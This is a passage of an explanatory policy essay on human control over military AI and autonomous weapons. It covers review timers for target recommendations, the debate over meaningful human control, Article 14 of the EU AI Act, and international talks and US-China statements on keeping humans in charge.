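The officers' reported 20 seconds per target in Gaza is four times what the test would require. A timer measures how long a recommendation has been on the screen, not whether anyone has examined it. If 100 recommendations arrive together, all 100 timers can run out in the same five seconds, leaving a single reviewer an average of a twentieth of a second for each. A better rule would count the time each reviewer spends on each target and require at least one source that the machine did not use.

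The article concedes that a five-second wait would not by itself have fixed the Tornado case, though it would have made a fix possible. The wait is a reasonable minimum safeguard against instant, automatic approval, but it does not show that the operator exercised judgement.

### What counts as human control

People who disagree about the five seconds often disagree about what a rule should protect. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued since 2013 for *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced. In most versions, the person who uses a weapon must understand how it works and what it will attack, and be accountable for the result. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI rules, told American lawmakers in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems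 could notice a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

Critics reply that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and that a strict version would ban defences that sailors depend on. A 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) partly addresses both points. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users can't predict, and limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship could satisfy such limits without anybody approving each burst.

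Others think a human in the loop is the wrong test, because people exercise control when they design and test a weapon, write its rules and decide where to send it. On this view, one person's approval at the end matters much less. The American directive largely follows this approach. Supporters of the approach can point to the Patriot accidents, in which the crews inherited software settings and training that made mistakes likely.

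The usual objection to judging the whole system is that control shared among hundreds of people can leave nobody responsible. The officer who wrote the rules didn't fire the weapon, and the crew only followed the rules. Small Wars Journal quotes the expert Tsotniashvili, who thinks ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The people who write rules months ahead also don't know that airliners will be taking off nearby on a given morning, while the operator might. Judging the whole system is still the better test for weapons that have to act in a second or two, provided that a named officer answers for each rule. When there are minutes to spare, control elsewhere in the system is a poor reason to leave out the operator's final check.

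Some commanders and officials worry most about speed. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. If one side's machines act in a second, a side that waits for human approval may lose before the approval comes. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the minimum it proposes would be a disadvantage against an opponent without one.

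This argument is strong for missile defence but weaker elsewhere, because approval is often not the slowest step. If an aircraft needs 30 minutes to reach a target, analysts can spend five of those minutes checking the target without delaying the strike. Firing quickly at the wrong target also wastes ammunition and can kill people on one's own side. When both sides speed up, each leaves the other less time to tell an attack from a mistake, so neither may be safer. One country can't solve this problem by slowing down alone, which is a reason to want an agreement.

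### Europe's rule on human oversight

The best-known civilian rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control.

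The article sets no minimum time. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Designers can therefore use pre-authorised rules for fast actions, but a company could also claim that a stop button counts as oversight even if nobody could press it in time. The law is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

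High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, so Article 14 could cover software that keeps a chlorine dose within safe limits. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws, which cover emergency braking.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

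The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore buy a target-recommendation system that does not meet Article 14, though the law of war would still apply. The exclusion would not cover the same software if a police force used it for ordinary policing.

### What governments have agreed with each other

No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text.

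A working draft from May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control". It also listed limits on targets, duration and area, much as the ICRC had proposed. These limits would be a sensible basis for regulating weapons that have to act in seconds, because people can set all three beforehand.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has moved faster, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further talks in New York. In November 2025 a committee voted 156 to 5 for a similar resolution, with the United States and Russia among those against. The Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence what other countries buy, but it wouldn't relieve the pressure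 to match a faster opponent.

The United States and China have made narrower statements. After meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was not a treaty and included no inspections. It also didn't define control, so a decision by a president who had eight minutes to respond to a computer's warning would satisfy it.

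Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers AI in general and doesn't mention weapons.

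Read literally, Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 statement, because it covers every military decision made with AI. It would forbid a Phalanx from firing by itself unless switching the gun to automatic beforehand counts as human involvement. It probably would count under the American directive. There is no written text, and China has not said whether it would count this as involvement.
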